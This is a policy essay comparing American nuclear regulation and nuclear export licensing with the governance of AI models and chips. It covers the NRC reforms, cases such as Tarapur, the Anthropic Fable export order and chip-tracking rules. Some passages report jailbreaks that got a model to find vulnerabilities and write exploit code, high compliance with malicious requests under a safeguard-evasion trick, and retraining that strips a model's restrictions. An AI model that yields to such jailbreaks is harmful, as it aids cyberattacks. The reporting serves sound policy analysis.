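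Most Chinese reactors are in China, so Russia has had more chances to carry its rules abroad. The World Nuclear Association's report includes examples of Russian designs for Belarus, China, Egypt, Finland, Hungary, India, Iran and Turkey, though Finland's buyer cancelled its order in 2022. In Turkey, where the Russian state company Rosatom is building four reactors at Akkuyu, the regulator has used a mix of Turkish regulations, IAEA standards and Russian rules. Hungary, which has decades of experience with Russian reactors, applies its own safety code within European Union law.

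These buyers depend less on their supplier's rules than Spain or Belgium did in the 1970s, because they can now draw on international standards. A Russian sale today probably brings fewer of the supplier's rules with it than an American sale once did. But the supplier still trains the operators, provides the fuel and knows the design best, often for the life of the plant.

American practice also reaches some buyers indirectly. South Korea based two of its reactors on Palo Verde, a plant in Arizona, and developed later models from that design, including the one it sold to the United Arab Emirates.

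### Rewriting the American rules

President Trump wants to win back this market. On May 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), which told the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months. The order's aims include lowering regulatory barriers to new reactors and maintaining America's "leading reputation for nuclear safety", which may conflict with each other.

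Under the order, the NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. Because the agency bills applicants by the hour, Trump also ordered a cap on those fees, so that a late review would cost the NRC money.

The NRC normally completes three to six rules a year and takes five to seven years to finish each one, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*. In May 2026 it had 33 rules in progress. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, conceded that some would miss the 18-month target of November 23. The table lists some of the main changes under Executive Order 14300.

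| Subject | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft crashes | Conditional expiry dates for some requirements to assess the impact | Final by May 2026 |
| Government-tested reactors | Companies can use an earlier authorisation by the Energy or War Department as evidence of safety | Final, October 2026 |
| Public hearings | Most disputes over a licence to end in about a year, the simplest in about six months | Final, October 2026 |
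| Outside experts | Advisory committee to concentrate on new designs and important safety issues | Final rule announced November 2026 |
| Fees | Fixed caps on some charges | Proposed by May 2026 |
| Licensing and oversight | Broad revision of the rules on licensing, siting and safety oversight | Proposed July 2026 |
| Radiation | End of the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" | Proposed July 2026 |

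The entries on aircraft and fees come from an NRC progress report (2026). The entry on government-tested reactors comes from the final rule, which still requires applicants to explain how an earlier authorisation meets NRC regulations. The advisory committee is the same one that sent the agency its comparison of foreign rules in 2004. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes its current chairman in support of the change.

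The radiation proposal departs furthest from international practice. American law limits a nuclear worker's dose to 5,000 millirem a year (a chest X-ray gives about 10), and the proposal would keep that limit. Owners must currently also keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, a principle known as ALARA. If a worker receives 400 millirem a year, far below the limit, the plant must still consider reasonable ways to reduce the dose, such as adding shielding. Under the proposal, the plant's duties would instead become stricter as doses rose towards the limit.

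ALARA follows from the linear no-threshold model, in which any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. In the executive order, Trump called the model unscientific. The NRC nonetheless proposes to keep the model and drop ALARA, according to AIP, a physics organisation. The NRC (2026) argued in its announcement that ALARA can add cost and complexity without measurably improving safety. The agency considered only clarifying the word "reasonable" but thought this would not settle the arguments, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

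The proposal would also relax a standard for radioactive releases, raising the permitted dose for a hypothetical person living at the edge of a plant's site from 10 to 25 millirem a year (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The NRC expects actual doses to be far lower, because people live farther away.

Losing ALARA would make the difference between American and international dose limits more important. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that workers receive an average of no more than 2,000 millirem a year, or 10,000 over five years. An American worker could legally receive 25,000 millirem over the same period. The NRC once decided that matching the recommendation was not worth the cost, since workers' actual doses were already lower, partly because of ALARA. Kathryn Higley, president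 of the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told McDermott that the United States may need to adopt the international limit if ALARA goes.

EU countries with American reactors could not copy the change. A 2013 EU directive requires them to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable and generally limits workers to the equivalent of 2,000 millirem a year. Westinghouse, which hopes to build Poland's first nuclear plant, will have to design for those requirements whatever the NRC decides, and it may find it simpler to offer the same protection in the United States.

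### Will the changes help American exports?

Reformers can point out that, according to the executive order, only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. Foreign buyers prefer a design that already runs in its home country, and slow licensing makes it harder for American companies to offer one. Nieh argues in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* that clear requirements help engineers design safe plants, and that the NRC is replacing an open-ended duty with definite thresholds.

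Licensing is only part of the problem. The two new reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, took 15 years and cost more than $36 billion. *White House Executive Orders Target Ambitious Nuclear Deployment in the United States*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls financing the largest obstacle for developers. The radiation proposal would save very little. The NRC estimates that it would save power plants, hospitals and laboratories a total of about $9.5 million a year, according to *NRC is (sort of) getting rid of "as low as reasonably achievable" standard*. If all of that went to the country's roughly 95 power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year.

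Critics worry most about the agency's independence. In *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator* (2025), three former NRC chairs, Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve, call the agency's requirements the "global gold standard" and warn that White House actions could undermine them. They object in particular to a February 2025 order that intruded on the autonomy of independent agencies. That June, Trump fired one of the five commissioners. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, from the Center on Global Energy Policy, summarises a roundtable at which one participant feared that the NRC would lose credibility as experienced staff left. Another pointed out that a future president could cancel all these orders, which would matter to anyone buying a reactor expected to run for 60 years.

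Some supporters of nuclear power share part of this concern. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes advanced reactors, said it would judge the radiation proposal by whether it maintained the country's reputation for safety and its leadership in nuclear energy.

Foreign regulators have said little publicly about the reforms, but they have reasons not to criticise a partner openly. Britain agreed to make more use of NRC assessments four months after Trump signed the order, which suggests that its government still trusted those assessments then. According to *Radiation Protection* (Webb, 2026), an essay by a campaigner, unions and environmental groups in several countries are urging their governments not to follow the American radiation proposal. If foreign regulators lose confidence in the NRC, the first sign may be that they ask more questions about American designs.

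American approval reassured buyers because a poor design would have struggled to get it, so its value will depend largely on how carefully the NRC reviews each design. If the NRC makes equally careful decisions in less time, its approval will be as reliable as before and American companies will have more plants to show foreign customers. If it meets its deadlines by checking less, a foreign ministry that still asks only whether a design is licensable in the United States will get less protection, even though its own rules have not changed. Canadian regulators are well placed to notice weaker reviews because they have examined the BWRX-300 themselves.

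### What travels with an AI model

A company that uses an AI model on the developer's servers is somewhat like Turkey at Akkuyu, where Rosatom will own and run the plant it is building. When a bank in Brazil sends a question to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the answer comes from computers that the developer or its business partner controls. The developer can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse, close an account and correct a fault for every customer at once. If California requires the developer to publish a plan for managing severe risks and the developer follows it, the Brazilian bank benefits even if Brazil's government does nothing.

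But Brazil has less control than Turkey, because Turkish inspectors can enter the plant at Akkuyu, while the AI developer's computers may be outside Brazil. The developer could relax its safeguards or withdraw the service, and Brazilian officials might learn of it only afterwards.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's monitoring or any filters on the developer's servers. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A reactor's owner, by contrast, needs fuel, spare parts and technical help for decades, which gives the supplier repeated chances to insist on safe operation.

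The model does keep what it learned in training, which can include another country's rules. China requires companies that offer AI chatbots to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese developers train their models to comply. CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 and found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than American models did. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model also complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The political restrictions therefore held up better after export than the protections against misuse. These models are now old, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to succeed, but the result shows that downloaded weights can carry one country's political rules into another.

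Users can also retrain an AI model to remove restrictions they dislike. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Someone else could use similar methods to make a model help with cyberattacks. A reactor's owner can also disable a safety system, but only at a known site that inspectors visit.

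Chinese AI models have spread quickly in the United States. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the American companies using them, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Startups and large companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, call the trend a security risk, and warn that removing the models later would take years.

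That warning may be too strong for some uses. A company that uses a model to summarise customer complaints can often replace it in weeks, far faster than anyone could replace a reactor. But a company that has retrained a model on its own data, tested it and built products around it would have to repeat much of that work to switch models.

The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. American companies could still use them elsewhere, and the government would have no record of most copies. The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models, much as it once subsidised reactor fuel to win customers from foreign designs. These models could spread American choices about what a model should refuse to do, at least among users who didn't change those settings.

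Exported AI models would give Washington less lasting influence than reactors did. Buyers of American reactors had to keep returning to the United States for fuel, whereas a company that has downloaded a model can run it indefinitely. If it wants a newer version, it will take the best one available from any country, and the best open-weight models now come from China.

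## Export licences and the conditions attached to them

A supplier's government has the most power over a technology before delivery, when it can still block the export. In nuclear trade, the United States uses that power to obtain promises that cover the reactor and its fuel for decades. It has also tried to attach conditions to exports of AI chips, and in June 2026 it briefly applied export controls to two AI models.

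### How an American reactor gets its export licence

Suppose an American company wants to sell a reactor and its fuel to a country that has no nuclear weapons. The two governments first need a cooperation agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The State Department negotiates it with technical help from the Energy Department, and the president approves it. Congress then has 90 days of session in which it can pass a law to block it. In a standard agreement the buyer's government promises to:

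- accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, including material from other suppliers
- use nothing it receives for explosives or any military purpose
- protect the material against theft
- ask for American consent before it passes anything on to a third country, enriches the uranium or reprocesses the used fuel
- return what it received, if Washington asks, after a nuclear test or a serious breach of safeguards.

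Reprocessing means extracting plutonium from used fuel. A large reactor discharges roughly 20 tonnes of used fuel a year, of which about 1%, or 200 kilograms, is plutonium. The IAEA assumes that a country could make a bomb with 8 kilograms, so one year's used fuel contains enough for about 25 bombs.

Once the agreement is in force, the company needs a licence for the particular sale:

1. It applies to the NRC under 10 CFR Part 110, the federal regulation on nuclear exports and imports.
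2. The State Department collects the views of the Energy, Defense and Commerce Departments, and the buyer's government confirms that the agreement will cover this shipment.
3. The NRC checks the sale against criteria in the law, which largely repeat the promises in the agreement, and decides whether the export would harm American security.
4. If the commissioners cannot approve it, the president can authorise the export instead, and Congress can overrule the president.

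Engineers who want to teach the buyer's staff how to build or run the plant may need separate permission from the Energy Department under a regulation called Part 810. The department also applies the regulation to "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled reactor designs to an Indian engineer in its Pittsburgh office, the department treats that as an export to India.

Exporters have long complained about this system. Glasgow, Teplinsky and Markus (2012) wrote *Nuclear Export Controls* for the Nuclear Energy Institute, whose members wanted faster licences. *Nuclear Export Controls* compared the US system with those of France, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The NRC usually took a year or more to license a first export of a reactor, major component or fuel, and the Energy Department took from six months to well over a year. Most of the other countries had a single licensing agency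 and firmer deadlines.

The consent rights can matter more to a buyer than the delay. A small country may prefer to send its used fuel abroad rather than build its own permanent store, and it would then need American permission decades from now. According to Glasgow and colleagues, Russia applies only the common rule of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, which requires the next recipient to give the same assurances as the first. Those assurances are routine, whereas Washington can refuse or delay its consent as it sees fit.

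American negotiators have sometimes obtained much more than the standard terms. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing. It later bought South Korean reactors, but it still needed the agreement because they contained American technology. The Emirates also secured the right to ask for new terms if the United States gave a neighbour a better deal.

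### Tarapur: a president overrules the NRC

The American company General Electric built two reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, and the United States agreed in 1963 to supply their fuel for 30 years. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a different reactor, which Canada had supplied. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities if they wanted American fuel, and India refused to do so.

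On May 16, 1980, the five NRC commissioners voted unanimously against two shipments totalling about 38 tons of fuel for Tarapur. President Carter authorised them in June. He feared that if the United States broke its contract, India would consider itself free to end the safeguards at Tarapur and reprocess the American fuel already there. He also wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan six months earlier. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block the shipments, but the law required both houses to object, and the Senate sided with Carter by 48 to 46.

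Carter had a point about the limits of an export licence. The threat to stop deliveries gives a buyer a reason to keep its promises, but a supplier that carries it out loses most of its influence. The United States settled the dispute in 1982 by arranging for France to supply the fuel. In 2008 it reopened nuclear trade with India, which put its civilian reactors under safeguards and kept its military ones outside. In 30 years, the 1978 law had therefore failed to get India to accept safeguards on all its reactors, though it did deny India most American nuclear technology for much of that time.

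### Napot Point: safety as the buyer's business

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's commissioners approved the export of a Westinghouse reactor to the Philippines without a full review of the danger to people there. Ten days later, they refused to approve the export of fuel to India.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) history of its assistance program, some members of Congress pressed the agency for an "FAA-type certification" of exported reactors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that an aircraft design is safe, and foreign authorities often build on its certificate. Environmental groups also sued over several export licences to force the NRC to examine safety and the environment as it did for reactors at home. The commissioners resisted and instead offered to help importing countries improve their own regulation.

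The Philippine plant gave the environmental groups a strong case. Westinghouse was to build it at Napot Point on the Bataan peninsula, near a volcano and 12 miles from the American naval base at Subic Bay. The groups argued that an accident would endanger Americans as well as Filipinos. They could also cite Carter's executive order telling federal agencies to consider how their decisions would affect the environment abroad.

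Most of the commissioners thought that a full review would conflict with international law, which leaves decisions about public health and safety to each state. They agreed to consider only the effects on American territory and on the global commons, such as the oceans, and issued the licence on May 6, 1980. The Natural Resources Defense Council, one of the environmental groups, sued the NRC, but in March 1981 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that American environmental law did not oblige the agency to study effects that would occur only in the Philippines. The court limited its ruling to nuclear exports and left open whether other federal projects abroad might need a review.

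By then President Ferdinand Marcos had stopped construction after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and a commission he appointed had found the plant unsafe. Work resumed after Westinghouse agreed to changes. Westinghouse had paid commissions to a businessman close to Marcos, and the Philippines later sued it for bribery. An American jury cleared the company in 1993.

The plant was nearly complete when Marcos fell from power in February 1986. After the Chernobyl accident two months later, the new president, Corazon Aquino, decided not to open the plant. Its operators never loaded the fuel, and it never supplied any electricity. It cost more than $2 billion, and Filipinos finished paying for it in 2007.

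The commissioners were right that American officials could not supervise the plant's operators or plan an evacuation of Bataan. But in practice, respecting Philippine sovereignty meant deferring to the decision of Marcos, who was ruling under martial law. An American safety review could have given his critics evidence they had few other ways to get.

Self-interest helps explain why the United States insisted on safeguards but not on safety. A bomb made from American fuel could threaten the United States or its allies, whereas most victims of an accident at Napot Point would have been Filipinos. Refusing a licence on safety grounds would also have cost Westinghouse a sale, and reviewing safety would have made the NRC partly responsible for whatever happened at the plants it approved.

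### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before sending either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered deemed exports, so Anthropic could not let its own foreign employees in the United States use the models without a licence.

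Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from Commerce that a company needs a licence for something the published rules do not list. Commerce had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but it had never used one so broadly.

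Lutnick's order cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item. The second ground applies only to a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons.

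The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. An administration official told Axios that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the model had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their defences (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Another official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

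Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. When Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 security executives and experts also urged Lutnick to lift the controls, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026). The government has not published the analysis behind its decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether it knew of something worse.

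The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Internet addresses show roughly where users are but not their citizenship, so they could not distinguish a French engineer working in Texas on a temporary visa, who counted as a foreign person, from an American colleague at the next desk.

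The government relented in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable was available to the public again the next day.

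By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which made the product somewhat less useful to customers. Anthropic had also promised the government that it would look for and fix security risks, work with officials on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

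These terms differ from those of a nuclear agreement, in which the government of a country that buys American reactor fuel makes promises about how it will use the fuel. In the Fable case, all the known promises came from the American seller, and the order served mainly to regulate a domestic company.

### Is using a model an export?

It is doubtful that Commerce had the power to do this. A customer abroad who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not a copy of the model. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

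Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology. Someone can ask the model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train a copy, a technique called distillation. But the export regulations already deal with a similar problem. A programmer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

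A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, before any court had settled the question.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick for his evidence and his criteria for lifting the controls, and whether other models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the department had assessed the risks itself. He confirmed that it had not sent the letter to other departments for the review that an ordinary licence application receives, according to S&P Global (2026).

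An NRC export licence gives both sides more protection. The criteria are in a public law, several departments comment, and when Carter overruled the commissioners, Congress could vote on his decision. But the process takes a year or more, and officials who believed a dangerous model was already in public use would not have waited that long. The Cato Institute opposes drug-style approval for AI but argued that the handling of Fable was worse, since companies at least know what the FDA requires. Kessler told the committee that developers now knew the department had tools to limit a model's spread if they ignored the voluntary review. Trump had set up that review by executive order ten days before the letter.

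### How other governments reacted

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the cutoff an example of what can happen "with overreliance on certain models" (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)). The British government asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). At a G7 summit, French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed America's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist" (SecurityWeek). He also explored ways for "trusted partners" abroad to get access (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026)).

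Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, compared the damage from the Fable order to the damage in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of internet traffic. Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary then and saw foreign customers start looking for alternatives to American technology. He thinks the order undercut the administration's own campaign to export American AI.

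The practical harm was smaller. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued a week into the ban that most European businesses could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to open-weight models that were only months behind. It made an exception for cyberdefence, where organisations need the best models to find weaknesses before attackers do. That exception is awkward for the government's case, because an order meant to protect security took a leading defensive tool away from American and allied organisations for two weeks.

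Access remained uneven after the ban. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency had only just begun testing Mythos 5, after months of talks, and did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. The UK's AI Security Institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### Conditions on AI chips

Chips are easier than models to control at a border because a company has to ship them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI diffusion rule, which offered chips in return for security measures (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*).

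The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Every other country would have a quota of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, which its government could double by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Data centre companies could get separate allowances if they met security standards. The rule also required licences for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models.

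This rule was the closest the United States has come to a section 123 system for AI, because foreign governments would have gained something by making promises. It angered many of those governments, including EU members in eastern Europe placed in the middle group while their western neighbours were in the first. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

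Commerce later moved from refusing almost all sales to China to allowing some with conditions. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for certain chips case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). A seller could ship to China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it had shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers so that banned organisations could not use the chips remotely.

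The most recent change took effect on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A data centre that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence. Data centres that already serve them have until February 17, 2027 to get one or risk losing future supplies. Computing for shopping and social media recommendations is exempt.

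Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. It applies to one data centre or to several that work as a linked system. A Chinese company that rented 500 H100s from each of three unconnected operators would stay under the limit with 1,500 chips in total, but would find it harder to train a single large model across the three sites.

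The new rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Commerce sees a high risk of smuggling, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. It formally repeals the diffusion rule, including the export category for model weights, which was the only published category that covered copies of a closed model. The repeal came five months after Commerce had treated the use of Fable as an export.

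| | Nuclear cooperation agreement | AI chip rules of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promises | The buyer's government | Mostly companies |
| Forbidden use | Weapons and other military purposes | Large-scale computing for companies based in China and other listed countries, without a licence |
| Passing it on | Only with American consent | Often needs an American licence |
| Who checks | IAEA inspectors | Sellers and data centres check their customers, and Commerce investigates |
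| If the buyer cheats | Washington can stop supplies and ask for its goods back | Penalties for companies, and possible trade restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion |

### What a buyer can promise, and who can check

The simplest promise is that a chip will stay where the seller sent it. Inspectors can check this by counting chips and comparing serial numbers, as the IAEA counts fuel assemblies. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering as part of the annual defence bill, would require a way to verify a chip's location, such as inspections, statements by the company or signals from the chip.

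A signal's travel time limits how far away a chip can be, because nothing travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply six milliseconds after sending a request, the signal took at most three milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away and could be in Malaysia but not in China.

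The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could do the tracking, according to Foster's account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing.

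*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a reader with no legal training, notes that the House version of the act mentions "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits. A smuggler who knows the audit date can borrow chips to fill the empty racks. The FDA had a similar problem with foreign drug factories that knew when inspectors were coming.

Officials can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. A buyer can also promise not to rent computing power to certain customers, but someone has to identify those customers. A Chinese company might rent through a new Singapore-registered firm whose owners are hard to trace. The data centre can ask for ownership records and watch for unusually large orders, but it has a financial incentive to accept customers. To check for themselves, American officials would need the host government's permission,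 which is hard to get in China.

A buyer's promise about what its chips will compute is the hardest to verify. Plutonium can only come from certain processes, and inspectors can weigh fuel, seal containers and test samples for traces of what a plant has done. The same chips, however, can train a model for designing medicines and then one for finding military targets, and they keep no trace of either. A data centre could log its large training runs, but inspectors would need a way to check that the logs were complete, and customers would object to outsiders examining their data.

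A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse directly instead of trusting a customer's promise. This makes nationality a poor basis for control. Anthropic, for example, could see what people asked Fable to do far more easily than it could verify their citizenship.

A cooperation agreement for AI could fill some of these gaps. Malaysia, for example, might let inspectors visit data centres without notice and examine their customer records in return for a guaranteed supply of chips. The diffusion rule offered governments a larger quota for cooperating, whereas under the November rule they risk import restrictions and tougher licensing if they tolerate evasion. That gives them a reason to police smugglers but little reason to open their data centres to American officials.

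Malaysia would probably also want protection against a sudden cutoff like the one in June 2026. A treaty could require notice and published reasons, but it would protect Malaysia only if later American governments kept to it. India, for example, had a written promise of fuel for 30 years, but Congress changed the conditions after 15.

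## Training, peer review and a treaty without penalties

The NRC can refuse an export licence, but it has no such leverage in most of its work abroad. It teaches foreign regulators, shares its tools and comments on draft laws, and the regulators are free to ignore its advice. The hardest test of this approach came after the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, when Western governments tried to get other Soviet-designed reactors repaired or closed.

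### What the NRC offers other regulators

Since the 1960s, foreign engineers have worked in American regulatory offices as "assignees", learning alongside American staff. Their own governments or the IAEA often paid for them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of its assistance program, American officials defended the arrangement partly because it gave them highly educated workers for free. Americans also went abroad. While Mexico was building its Laguna Verde plant, it asked the NRC to station someone in Mexico City to help with inspections. The whole effort was small, taking about two full-time staff in the mid-1970s and ten by 1980.

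The NRC also shares the computer programs, known as codes, that its staff use to model accidents. A regulator without such a code can't easily check the safety calculations that a plant's owner submits. With one, its staff can enter the plant's data, simulate a broken pipe and see whether the fuel gets as hot as the owner predicted. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to the United States of America* (2011) praised the NRC for enabling other regulators to do their own calculations.

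Some countries needed help with more basic matters. In the early 1990s Ukraine was running 14 reactors, and its new regulator had no formal authority over them. NRC staff helped the Ukrainians write laws and regulations and set up an enforcement system. They also worked with Russian officials to model Russia's regulator on the NRC. Ivan Selin, the NRC's chairman, told Congress in 1993 that the programme would be a success when regulators in the region had "the authority and the will" to shut down plants that broke safety rules.

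The NRC worried that other governments would use its name to vouch for their own nuclear safety. In the 1970s, Middle Eastern countries asked it to help review reactors they had bought from European companies. American diplomats liked the idea, but the commissioners feared that the agency's reputation would suffer if it was associated with reviews to which it had contributed little. Commissioner Richard Kennedy thought that a country with almost no ability to assess safety might take any praise from "the great United States guys" as proof that its plants were in good shape. Even joining an IAEA mission could look like an endorsement of the host country's whole regulatory system.

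This was awkward for the NRC because the countries most likely to misuse its approval were often those that most needed its help. It had offered training instead of judging the safety of exports such as the Philippine reactor, but training could also be mistaken for a judgement of safety. The problem eased once the IAEA had published more safety standards, because NRC staff could then help a country meet those standards without vouching for the result themselves.

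### Soviet-designed reactors after Chernobyl

Two Soviet designs worried Western experts most. The RBMK was the type that exploded at Chernobyl. The VVER-440/230 was a pressurised water reactor, like many Western ones, but lacked a containment building and adequate emergency cooling for the core. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000) counted 59 Soviet-designed power reactors in operation, including 14 RBMKs and 11 VVER-440/230s. GAO reported that the owners of these 25 reactors could not economically bring any of them up to Western standards.

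Germany closed the old reactors at Greifswald, in the former East Germany, in 1990, but other countries had no rich partner to supply them with electricity. In 1992 the G7 governments called for the closure of the most dangerous reactors but did not offer to pay for replacements. Western estimates put the cost of raising the region's reactors to Western standards at $20 billion. A 1993 study by the World Bank and other institutions found that replacing the riskiest ones with other sources of energy would cost about $21 billion.

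Donors had contributed about $1.9 billion by 2000, including $545 million from the United States. The money paid for training, fire doors, control room equipment and support for regulators, and some of it clearly helped. Operators at Khmelnytskyy in Ukraine had learned only from books until the United States gave them a simulator of their control room. They later handled a real incident without shutting down the reactor, because they had practised the procedure.

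But almost all of the riskiest reactors kept running. Ukraine closed one at Chernobyl in 1996, when it could not afford to replace worn-out components. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1996) noted that Armenia had restarted one at its Metsamor plant. In 1997 nuclear plants produced 83% of Lithuania's electricity and 47% of Ukraine's. They also heated nearby towns and employed thousands of people who had no other work. By comparison, Western governments could offer only advice and a small part of the cost.

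The aid may even have kept some reactors open. In May 1999 Russia's economy minister thanked the donors for helping to modernise his country's plants, including those the donors wanted closed. A month later the US Energy Department refused to replace a steam valve at one of the old Russian reactors, because doing so might extend the reactor's life. It is hard to separate improving safety from extending a reactor's life, because even a fire door helps keep a plant in business by making it less likely to burn down.

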